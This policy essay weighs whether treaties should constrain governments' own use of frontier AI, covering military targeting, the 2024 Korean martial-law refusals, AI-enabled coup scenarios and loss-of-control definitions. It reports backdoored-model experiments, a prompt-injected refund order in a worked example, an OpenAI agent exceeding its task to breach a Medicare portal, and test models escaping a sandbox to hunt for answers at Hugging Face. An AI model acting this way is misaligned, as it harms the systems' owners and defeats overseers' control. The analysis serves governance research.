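# Should treaties bind governments' own use of frontier AI more tightly than private use?

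## Governments as users of frontier AI and the argument for binding them

Governments now use the same frontier AI models as companies and private citizens, in tax offices as well as in wars, but most of the promises about those models come from the companies that build them. In 2024, sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu.ai, signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a voluntary list of promises on testing models and managing severe risks. Under these commitments, companies should consult and inform governments, but nothing in them covers what a ministry or an army does with a model. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is a binding treaty that covers public authorities, but its parties may choose not to apply it where they are protecting national security.

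### What counts as state use of frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and often act as agents. The Seoul text similarly describes models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". General-purpose models differ from software with a single function, a distinction that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, also draws. A face-matching camera at a border falls outside the term because it does only one thing, however much harm it can do. The frontier moves, so a treaty that named particular models would be out of date within months.

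An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Singapore's officials concede that there is no consensus on what an agent is, in a framework quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026). The lack of approval for each action is what matters for governments. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) also describes agents as changing official records "without per-step human approval".

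*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from a state revenue department. One agent reads a citizen's complaint, a second looks up the land record and drafts a reply, and a third updates the file, sends the notice and can pay refunds of up to 5,000 rupees. A scanned attachment contains a line of text, readable by the model but invisible to a person, with a claim that the matter is settled and an order to pay a refund. The first agent summarises the attachment accurately, the second treats the summary as part of the file, and the request goes to the third. Every component has worked as designed, but public money is about to be paid out although no official decided to pay it. An official using an assistant still makes and carries out the decision, whereas one using an agent sets its scope beforehand and handles the exceptions.

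State use means the use of a model by a public authority or by a contractor acting for one. The definition includes contractors because they do so much of the work. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors were involved in developing 72% of the fully deployed US federal uses for which agencies disclosed the developer. Security services means police, intelligence agencies and armed forces.

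### Four roles and four instruments

Governments regulate other people's AI, buy AI, use it for their own tasks and develop their own systems. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework agreement under which the French company Mistral AI supplies models, software and services to France's armed forces. South Korea's science ministry builds its own AI systems through an in-house team called AI Sapiens. The team's first agent compiles a morning digest of AI trends for other agencies, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

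These roles conflict. The officials who would write limits on state use work for the same government as the officials who would have to follow them. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can also do things no private customer can, as the Pentagon did in 2026 when it blacklisted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in a dispute over contract limits. And a treaty in which each party promises only to regulate its companies binds governments as regulators but not as buyers, users or developers of AI.

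Four kinds of instrument can limit what a government does with a model, and they differ mainly in who can change them.

| Instrument | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Treaty | The parties together; one party alone can only withdraw, on the treaty's terms |
| Statute | The legislature |
| Internal directive | The head of government or the ministry that issued it |
| Contract | Buyer and supplier together; either may decline to renew, and the buyer may go elsewhere |

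The US federal inventory of AI uses is a public list that agencies must compile each year. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, it began as an executive order in the last days of the first Trump administration, and Congress then wrote the requirement into statute. The list has survived two changes of president. The test for which entries need extra safeguards was set by directive, so the second Trump administration could replace it with a memorandum. The Biden test covered systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the new test covers those that form "the principal basis" for one. Brookings matched entries across two years of the inventory and found 32 that were no longer flagged as needing the safeguards, nine of them law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32, the agency's reason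 was that the system was not the principal basis for a decision.

A directive also has limits. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the order renamed the Pentagon's AI office but changed no regulations, because that would take legislation. The office's redesigned website has dropped all but two officials. An October 2026 bill from senators of both parties would have the defence secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

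Contracts restrict governments less than they appear to, because a supplier's limits hold only while the buyer has no alternative. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, about 90% of classified work had already moved to other suppliers by September 2026.

A government can undo or escape a directive or a contract on its own, and a statute whenever it controls the legislature. Only a treaty gives other states a say. That is the main advantage of a treaty, but it is a modest one, because a treaty still needs domestic law and willing officials to have any effect inside a ministry.

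### The scale of state use

The best public count comes from that US inventory. The consolidated 2025 edition, which the White House budget office (OMB) published in April 2026, has 3,611 entries. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them. Each entry is a "use case", meaning a scenario in which an agency designs, buys or uses AI for its work, so a chatbot for a whole department and a small image classifier each count once. The growth figures are unreliable. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105% on the year before, while Brookings gives 69%, which implies a considerably larger 2024 total. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to a change in reporting.

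Many of the entries are not frontier AI. Versions of Microsoft's Copilot appear in 102 entries and Claude in 25. But an OMB official quoted by FedScoop said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. Agencies classed 445 entries as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of these, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* lists 114 at Justice and 55 at Homeland Security. According to Brookings, more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lack some of the risk information that OMB requires.

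OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) excludes from the inventory the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and any AI that forms part of a national security system at other agencies. The inventory does cover police work, and 170 of the Justice Department's entries support law enforcement. There is no list for the rest of the security services, and the evidence of their AI use consists of officials' speeches and newspapers' unnamed sources.

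That evidence varies in quality. In January 2026 US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 February that they had used Claude through the data company Palantir. Reuters repeated the claim in *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not verify it. Grantland and colleagues, writing in April, still had no confirmed details of what the model did, which may have been planning or summarising documents.

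The reports on Iran are better supported. The United States began an air and missile campaign there on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites White House figures that it struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Commanders relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications on one map, then proposes which unit should strike a target and with what. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described this publicly in March. Claude had been part of the platform since late 2024, and commanders could use it to list targets by type, rank them by importance and update the lists after each round of damage reports. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a report that the regional command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification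 and simulating battle scenarios". The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, adds that the Pentagon was reportedly using AI to assess whether strikes were legal. The evidence that Maven used Claude no longer comes only from anonymous sources. While explaining the move to other suppliers, Michael compared Claude on the record with the ChatGPT and Grok models that Maven's users had since tried.

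The language model's own contribution is less clear. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it. It also cites an army exercise in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. That exercise took place in 2023 and 2024, mostly or wholly before Claude arrived, so the gain came from older kinds of AI and better software. On the campaign's first day, a US cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. This is weak evidence of an AI error, because US maps had not recorded that a former military building was now a school, and officials told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. In public accounts, a person still selects the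 target and orders the strike, so Maven, though very fast, is an assistant in the sense above.

China has a written policy on civilian government use of AI. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the national planning commission, propose thirteen uses for government offices. Most are clerical, but one is "assisted law enforcement", in which a model searches for leads, drafts case reports and recommends how to handle the case. The guidelines confine models to a "supportive" role but also encourage departments to explore AI agents, without explaining how to reconcile the two. They keep classified material off unclassified models and leave AI in classified systems to the secrecy authorities. The guidelines are an internal directive, and the issuing agencies say they will adjust them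 over time.

### The argument in four premises

Reconstructed as a single argument, the case for tighter treaty duties runs like this:

1. State use of frontier AI carries dangers that private use carries less or not at all.
2. Present rules leave those dangers largely open.
3. A treaty could add limits that states would accept and that others could check.
4. The gain is worth the cost.

Therefore treaties should bind state use more tightly than private use.

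Because the conclusion compares governments with private users, premise 1 must do so too. It requires only that some dangers arise from what states alone may do, such as imprisoning people, or waging war and keeping the details secret. Governments need not be worse than companies, nor state use more dangerous overall. Private use is clearly dangerous too, since criminal groups already use general-purpose models in cyberattacks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Where a danger is the same for both, the argument supports at most an equal rule, meaning a duty that applies in the same terms to public and private users of the same model.

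Where a treaty or law exempts governments' security use of AI from duties that companies must meet, it binds states less tightly than private users. Removing the exemption would only make the rules equal. Binding states more tightly would be a further step that needs its own justification.

Premise 2 could hold for armies but not for welfare offices. American civilian agencies already face rules on testing, monitoring and appeals for high-impact uses of AI, though they comply unevenly. Older laws that don't mention AI may also forbid much of what people fear.

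Premise 3 seems the weakest, because its two halves conflict. States will readily sign a vague limit, but nobody can check whether they comply with it. A limit precise enough to check would require a state to open up systems that it keeps secret from its rivals and sometimes from its own parliament.

The costs in premise 4 include slower public services and the risk of falling behind a rival that stays outside the treaty or cheats. A treaty can also weaken democracy by forbidding a government to do what voters elected it to do.

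### Four cases

Abstract premises are easy to agree with, so it helps to have invented but plausible users to try them on.

A welfare office runs an agent that reads claims, compares them with tax and employment records, and grants, cuts or refuses the benefit. Staff see only appeals and the files the agent flags. A claimant it wrongly refuses cannot take her claim to a competing welfare office. This is the closest of the four to ordinary administration. The US Social Security Administration lists 17 AI uses that support its services and benefits processing, though a supporting tool does less than an agent that decides claims.

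A domestic intelligence unit uses a model to merge phone, travel, bank and social media records and produce a list of suspects. An officer reads the list before anyone acts on it, so the unit can claim that the model is never the principal basis for a decision. The people on the list do not know it exists, and no public inventory mentions it.

A defence ministry could give an AI agent an objective and let it draw up a plan and send orders to units over the ministry's network, without an officer approving each order. This would go a step further than any use of AI publicly described in Iran.

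The comparison case is a bank that uses the same model as the other three to screen its customers for fraud and money laundering, and closes accounts based on its output. Losing a bank account can be as bad for a family as losing a benefit, so if the model makes as many mistakes at the bank as at the welfare office, the case for binding the office more tightly needs a reason other than the error rate. Perhaps the reason is that the customer can try another bank, or that a regulator can inspect this one. The bank's screening counts as private use because the bank is not a state contractor, but it does some of the state's work, since the law requires much of this screening and banks report their suspicions to the authorities.

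## Misuse of AI by those who hold state power

State misuse means officials or leaders using AI to break the law, repress people or escape checks on their power. Premise 1 holds only if something about the state's position makes its misuse worse than private misuse, or harder to stop. The candidates are its use of force, its power to compel people to hand over data, its secrecy, and the number of people it needs to carry out its decisions.

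### What sets the state apart

A state may lawfully arrest people, imprison them and, in war, kill them. The bank in the comparison case can close an account because of a bad output, but it can't detain the customer, and the police would arrest its staff if they tried. If the domestic intelligence unit works from a list that someone has biased against the opposition, the police arrest the people on the list. People harmed by the state have to seek help from another part of the same state, while a company's victims can usually turn to the state for help.

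Governments also hold data that people had to hand over, such as tax files and passport photographs. Most of it used to go unread because reading it took staff. Moscow's metro has a system called Sfera that lets passengers pay with their faces. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces Sfera's links to public-service, local-government and passport databases, and cites reports that by 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Banks also hold some compulsory data, because the law requires them to check their customers' identities, but they can't link it to everyone's passport file.

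A court or regulator can usually order a company to disclose its records, but a government decides for itself what to classify. Suppliers see little of how governments use their AI systems, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Government contracts often require the supplier to retain no data, and legislatures often lack both access and technical staff.

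A government also needs many people to exercise these powers, and that need has acted as a check on it. An order to arrest a politician passes through commanders, lawyers, dispatchers and drivers, any of whom can refuse, ask for the order in writing, or delay. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which this ties a government to its population. A government that harms the people from whom it recruits its police and soldiers risks being overthrown by its security forces, or by others while those forces stand aside. The forces can also refuse particular orders, as whole organisations or individually.

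An AI agent that draws up arrest lists or sends orders to units has no family among the people it targets, and it carries on unless its designers gave it a reason to stop. Kulveit and colleagues list this among AI's attractions for governments, because AI systems that a government can control don't build rival power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. This risk differs from loss of control because the harm comes from a system doing exactly what its operator wants.

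### Who refused in Seoul

Two years of trials have made Forethought's account of South Korea look too simple. Forethought uses the country as its example of the human check, writing that "various commanders" refused orders in 2024 and probably prevented something much worse.

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. He sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which has a constitutional right to demand that martial law end. According to the Constitutional Court's verdict, published in translation as *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025), he told the special forces commander and others to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025) reports that Yoon denied giving any such order. Some lawmakers climbed over the wall to get in. At 01:02 the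 next morning, the Assembly voted to demand an end to martial law, and the troops soon withdrew.

Three days later the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, said he had defied a "clearly illegal" order to drag lawmakers out, as Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) reported. In September 2026 a Seoul court convicted Kwak and four other top commanders of playing key roles in an insurrection. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) lists sentences of nine years for Kwak and up to 18 for the others. According to 최's *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년"* (2026), the court found that Kwak had taken the lead in sending special forces to the Assembly and trying to block the vote, but reduced his sentence because he had cooperated with investigators from early on. Another court had sentenced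 Yoon to life in prison in February, and his appeal was still pending in September.

The men at the top mostly passed the orders on, and the resistance came from lower down. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names several of the people involved. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval the helicopters needed to enter Seoul's airspace, turned them down three times, starting at 22:46, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flights were for. They landed at 23:40, about 40 minutes late. Special forces operations depend on units moving at the same moment, so the delay upset the rest of the plan (The Diplomat, 2025). Seven lawyers in the military's counterintelligence command objected to seizing the election commission's servers. A lawyer at the army's 1st Corps advised that the martial law order was unconstitutional, and the corps sent no troops, although other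 corps did.

Even Won's list needs a correction, because it includes Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who became famous for telling his troops not to cross the bridge to the Assembly's island. In August 2026 a special prosecutor charged Cho with ordering the deployment and the preparation of batons, reversing an earlier decision not to prosecute him (서울신문, *종합특검, “서강대교 넘지 말라” 조성현 대령 ‘내란 가담혐의’ 기소*, 2026). The charge is not a conviction, but that month a court did convict two field commanders who had led special forces to the Assembly, and sentenced them to 12 and 10 years (윤, *“내란 도모 못하도록 경종 울려야”… 법원, ‘계엄 가담’ 김현태 징역 12년 선고*, 2026).

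The evidence still suggests that the soldiers acted slowly. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to what it called the "passive performance of duties" among soldiers and police officers. The criminal court similarly found that soldiers used no direct force at the scene because field commanders and their men did their jobs half-heartedly and citizens stood in the way. The newspaper 경향신문 (Kyunghyang Shinmun) later published an exchange from a helicopter that had gone back for more troops. The pilot asked whether the men were still not boarding, and a crew member answered that they hadn't even approached. The exchange doesn't show whether the men were reluctant or confused. Assembly staff also blocked the way, and one security officer held on to two soldiers as they pushed past his colleagues (Park, 2026, *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts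 holding off martial law troops*).

Some of the refusals would survive automation. An airspace agent with a rule against clearing flights of unknown purpose would have turned the helicopters away, as Colonel Kim did, unless the martial law commander could rewrite the rule for every control desk at once. Designers can also train an agent to decline illegal orders, which is the idea behind law-following AI. But much of what protected the Assembly was people carrying out orders slowly without formally refusing them, and no ministry will buy a system that deliberately works slowly. An automated force would probably lose that protection even if its designers meant well.

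It is only one case, in a democracy whose citizens remember military rule, and the plan may have been too poorly organised to succeed anyway. Officials also can't be relied on to resist. Won herself stresses how rarely they do, and the other army corps did send troops.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what could happen if a leader no longer needed the support of military officers. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills that matter for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy and cyberattack, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they judged these capabilities to be far beyond existing systems. Models have improved a great deal since then, but robot armies are still a long way off, so the full scenario is a forecast.

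One route is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce answers to one person. Forethought's military scenario starts with a rivalry between two powers. Officials hurry to buy robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. I think the scenario is believable because nobody in it was planning a coup when the ministry signed the contract.

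A second route is a secret loyalty, where a model appears to serve its users but covertly advances the interests of one actor. Forethought describes a company chief who has replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems and directs them to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation passes it to the next until a compromised model reaches the armed forces. The evidence that hidden behaviour can survive inspection comes from experiments in which researchers planted it themselves. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, summarises two. In one, from 2024, models wrote sound code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security holes when told it was 2024. Naive attempts to remove the trigger failed, and the models learned to hide their reasoning instead. In the other, auditors searched for a planted goal. The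 teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and training data found it, but the team that could only question the model, as is the case for most outside auditors, did not.

Forethought considers the heads of AI companies the most likely source of secret loyalties, while the Foundation for American Innovation worries about the US executive branch. Every American body now able to test frontier models belongs to the executive branch, which also grants developers' chip export licences, enforces antitrust law against them and signs government contracts with them. A developer may therefore shape its models to please the evaluator without being asked. I find this description of the incentives plausible, but it doesn't show that developers act on them.

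The last route is exclusive access, in which a few officials or executives have powerful models that nobody else can use. They could plan a takeover with better advice than their opponents, or hack into military systems that others had deployed. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. A mild form of exclusive access already exists. Forethought's policy post mentions a recent US executive order that gives parts of the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Governments have good reasons to test a model early, and a month's head start is very far from a coup, but a year's head start would matter more.

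The three routes don't support premise 1 equally. Singular loyalty in the armed forces is a danger specific to state use, because only states have armed forces to automate. Secret loyalties mostly begin with whoever trains the model, which is usually a company. Exclusive access can arise in governments or in private companies. A treaty meant to prevent AI-enabled coups would therefore have to bind developers about as firmly as governments on the last two routes, and the case for binding governments more tightly rests largely on the first.

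### The slower case

Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose control of the state without a coup. States have extended schooling, rights and the vote partly because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI systems produced most of the wealth and staffed most of the offices, states would need their citizens less. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them on legislation, draft it, and even tell them what existing law says. Oversight boards would still meet, but the decisions they reviewed would be too complicated for them to follow. Protest would also be less effective, because a state with good enough surveillance could break up unrest before it grew.

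Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with rentier states, which live off oil or similar income and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Such states can buy the loyalty of elites and armies and tend to listen less to everyone else. The comparison is suggestive but loose. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because its democracy was already well established when the oil income began. If so, established institutions may hold up better than Kulveit and colleagues fear, at least for a while.

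This drift only partly fits the definition of state misuse, because most of it is legal and it can happen without anyone intending it. A treaty rule against misuse would not address it. Only a limit on how far a state may automate its police, army and courts would do so, and that is a much bigger demand to make of a government.

### Evidence from systems already in use

Sania and colleagues studied the less speculative part of the problem. They traced six AI systems, in countries ranging from liberal democracies to closed autocracies, and divided each system's history into ten stages, from the first idea through purchase, testing and launch to its present state. They used public sources in English, including investigative journalism, procurement notices and technical audits, gathered mostly in July and August 2025. At each stage they looked for features that serve any of six authoritarian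 practices, such as repressing people before any offence or keeping safeguards that exist only on paper.

| System | Where | What it does or did | What Sania and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Record number plates for police, businesses and residents' associations | Officers log vague reasons for searches, so audits catch little |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Pick out suspects for the police | Operators have wide discretion and procedures vary |
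| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flagged welfare applications for possible fraud | The city dropped it after bias audits |
| Lavender | Gaza (Israeli army) | Recommended people as military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on a name |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Pools personal data to flag people to the police | Simple fixed rules, with no machine learning, decided whom to detain |
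| Sfera | Moscow | Takes metro payments by face | Police reportedly arrested past protesters ahead of public holidays |

The researchers had expected the features to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but found no clean split. In both, data from offices unrelated to policing flowed into police systems. Russia's 2022 biometric data law does not restrict security and law enforcement bodies, and British police use of facial recognition rests on a patchwork of recommendations. Human review failed in more than one place. The Israeli army says analysts check each Lavender recommendation against international law and its own directives. Investigative reports, however, describe analysts who, under pressure to meet performance standards, checked only whether the target was male, in a system with an error margin of 10%.

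If the Lavender reports are right, people were involved but no longer acted as a check, because they had neither the time nor the incentive to refuse. The usual remedy, a duty to keep a person in the process, would therefore have changed little.

The study can't tell us how common any of this is. Sania and colleagues picked systems that already counted as surveillance, predictive policing or information control, and they left features that might prevent abuse for later work. A welfare tool that Amsterdam tested, audited and scrapped therefore sits in the same list as a platform that helped to fill detention camps. The contrast between the two seems at least as informative as the features they share. SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled, and they could point to published results in which it did worse than the existing process. (Lavender may also be out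 of use, but nobody has confirmed it.)

Most of the six are also narrow systems that read number plates, match faces or score applications, not general-purpose models. Sania and colleagues conclude that the danger does not depend on highly capable AI. A treaty about frontier AI would therefore miss most of the systems with a documented record of abuse. General-purpose models might make such systems cheaper, since an agent could do much of the database linking for which Xinjiang's police needed a dedicated platform. That is a reasonable guess, but the six cases provide no evidence for it.

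Businesses, residents' associations and private citizens own the data their Flock Safety cameras collect, and informal sharing with the police lets federal agencies get round state laws on number-plate data. Rules that covered only the government's own systems would not prevent this.

### Objections and replies

Companies can concentrate power too. Forethought concedes in its policy post that a chief executive who no longer needs thousands of employees no longer has to worry about their objections, but it still regards government as a special case because of its size and its monopoly on legitimate violence. That distinction seems right for the use of force. A company that wanted to rule a country would have to capture the state's forces or build its own, and states are well equipped to stop it from building its own. The distinction is weaker for secret loyalties, where a rule that binds governments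 and companies equally, or binds developers more strictly, fits better.

Another objection is that constitutions already forbid all this, but a constitution may not be enforced if AI is used to keep institutions from acting. South Korea's constitution worked in the end, when the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon 111 days after receiving the case. *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* (Hong, 2025) praises the ruling for its care. But the judges had a case to decide only because the Assembly was still free to vote for impeachment. If an automated force had sealed the Assembly building within ten minutes, it isn't obvious who would have enforced the constitution.

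The objection applies to treaties too, because a president who ignores his own constitution will not stop for an international agreement. A treaty that merely repeated the prohibition would add very little. It could add something by shaping the safeguards in place before a crisis, such as which orders military systems accept and how many suppliers they come from. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards before seizing power, but argues that no one person can remove all of them and that some leaders would never try to seize power without a clear opportunity.

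Another argument is that AI could make officials easier to monitor. Models write out their reasoning and create records automatically, and other AI systems can scan those records for signs of abuse, which they can't do with an officer's memory. The Korean trials give this some support, since the court relied partly on a written memo in which the counterintelligence commander, Yeo In-hyung, had set out the arrests of 14 people and the seizure of the election servers. Detailed logs would have been better evidence. But a log helps only if someone outside the chain of command can read it, and Flock Safety's search records show that people can fill in logs carelessly. Logs might also help convict a general two years later, but the Assembly needed 40 minutes that night. Software that sent alerts straight to a court or a parliamentary committee could reduce the delay, if a government would accept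 it for secret work.

Finally, AI strengthens the people who defend democracy. Journalists could use it to track what governments buy, and citizens could use it to check whether a video or document is genuine. Forethought considers these uses promising because takeovers usually need secrecy and a well-informed public is harder to surprise, but it acknowledges that they would not help against a sudden takeover with advanced weapons. In slower takeovers, a lot depends on which models each side has. Congressional offices in the United States largely use the same commercial products as the public, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, while parts of the executive now get new models earlier. Even with the same models, an opposition party would be at a disadvantage because it has no tax files or intercepted calls to analyze.

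## How a government can lose control of its own AI

Premise 1 covers loss of control as well as deliberate misuse by officials. A government loses control of an AI system when the system does something its operators never intended and they fail to stop it in time. Like misuse, this danger supports tighter duties for states only if state use makes it more likely or more harmful than private use does.

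### What counts as loss of control

A government loses control of an AI system when the system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. If a welfare office's AI agent refuses a valid claim and a clerk reverses the refusal that afternoon, the agent has malfunctioned but the office is still in control. How quickly operators must act depends on the harm. The welfare office may have days before a claimant falls behind on her rent, while a defence ministry whose agent has sent a unit a wrong order may have minutes.

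Official definitions differ on how severe a loss of control must be to count. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU AI Act, describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term to cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. In a playbook for officials, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the EU wording with an earlier edition of the safety report. They note that an AI system that cheats on a test arguably meets the EU definition but not the report's stricter one.

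The playbook sorts harm from AI into three degrees. Deviation is harm that people can easily contain, such as when a coding agent wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent, and human extinction is the main example. The playbook separates deviation from loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold adapted from a US homeland security assessment.

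That threshold may suit a national risk register, but it is a poor basis for a rule on ministries. An AI agent that orders a patrol across a disputed border might do almost no harm before an officer recalls the patrol, or it might start a war. A definition based on whether the operators could stop the system promptly also covers the cases that do little harm, while there is still time to learn from them.

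Definitions also differ on whose control matters. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control from the developer's point of view, while *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, defines it from the operator's. The operator's view fits governments better because a ministry seldom builds the model it uses. The supplier might know how to correct a model that the ministry's staff cannot correct, but have no access to the copy on a classified network.

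Several other failures look similar from outside. The defence ministry's agent could go wrong in any of these ways:

| Failure | Who wants the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Nobody | The agent sends orders nobody intended, and officers notice too late or cannot halt it |
| State misuse | An official or leader | A minister has the agent move troops to the capital before a vote |
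| Ordinary malfunction | Nobody | The agent sends fuel to the wrong depot, and an officer corrects the order at once |
| Hacking | An outsider | A rival's intelligence service feeds the agent false orders |
| Dependence on a supplier | The supplier or its government | The supplier withdraws the model and planning stops |

Hacking and loss of control can overlap. In the revenue department example, the refund order hidden in a scanned attachment is hacking because an outsider wrote it. It also becomes loss of control if the agent keeps paying and no official can stop the payments. Any treaty would have to spell this out, since the US defence documents that Stix and colleagues reviewed sometimes use "loss of control" to mean that an enemy has taken over a weapon.

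Loss of control is also different from misalignment, which means that a system pursues objectives its developers or operators did not intend. Uuk and colleagues note that people can still control a misaligned system if the safeguards around it are good enough. The distinction matters for rules because a ministry can test whether its off switch works far more easily than it can test what objectives a model pursues. The safety report also distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they can no longer check them. This resembles the slow drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it needs different remedies.

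### Three sets of incidents in 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was the operator in all of the best-documented incidents of 2026, and none happened in a government's own deployment. A government was the victim in the first case.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw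 the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He raised the case in a speech at the United Nations. Three other government systems were potentially compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). The government has since set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

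The harm was small, but the case fits the definition. The agent went well beyond its task, and OpenAI could not have stopped it promptly because nobody there noticed for weeks. If a ministry ran a similar agent, the victim would likewise depend on the ministry to report what happened. OpenAI took almost twelve weeks to tell Australia, and an intelligence agency whose agent had strayed into an ally's health system would have stronger reasons to keep quiet. Without complete records and enough staff to search them, the agency might never find out itself.

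The July incident was more serious. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment with only one narrow connection to the internet. It had deliberately weakened the training and settings that make the models refuse dangerous requests. The models got out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

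Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face notified law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It later deactivated the research prototype involved.

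Military cyber units have similar reasons to loosen refusals, since a model that declines to attack anything is useless to them. If a unit's test escaped in the same way and ended up in a rival's ministry, the rival government would probably assume an attack, and it might act on that assumption well before five days had passed. Hugging Face's chief executive could say he believed there was no malicious intent, because he was dealing with a company that had come forward. Whether the unit's state would be legally responsible for an agent that exceeded its orders is a separate question.

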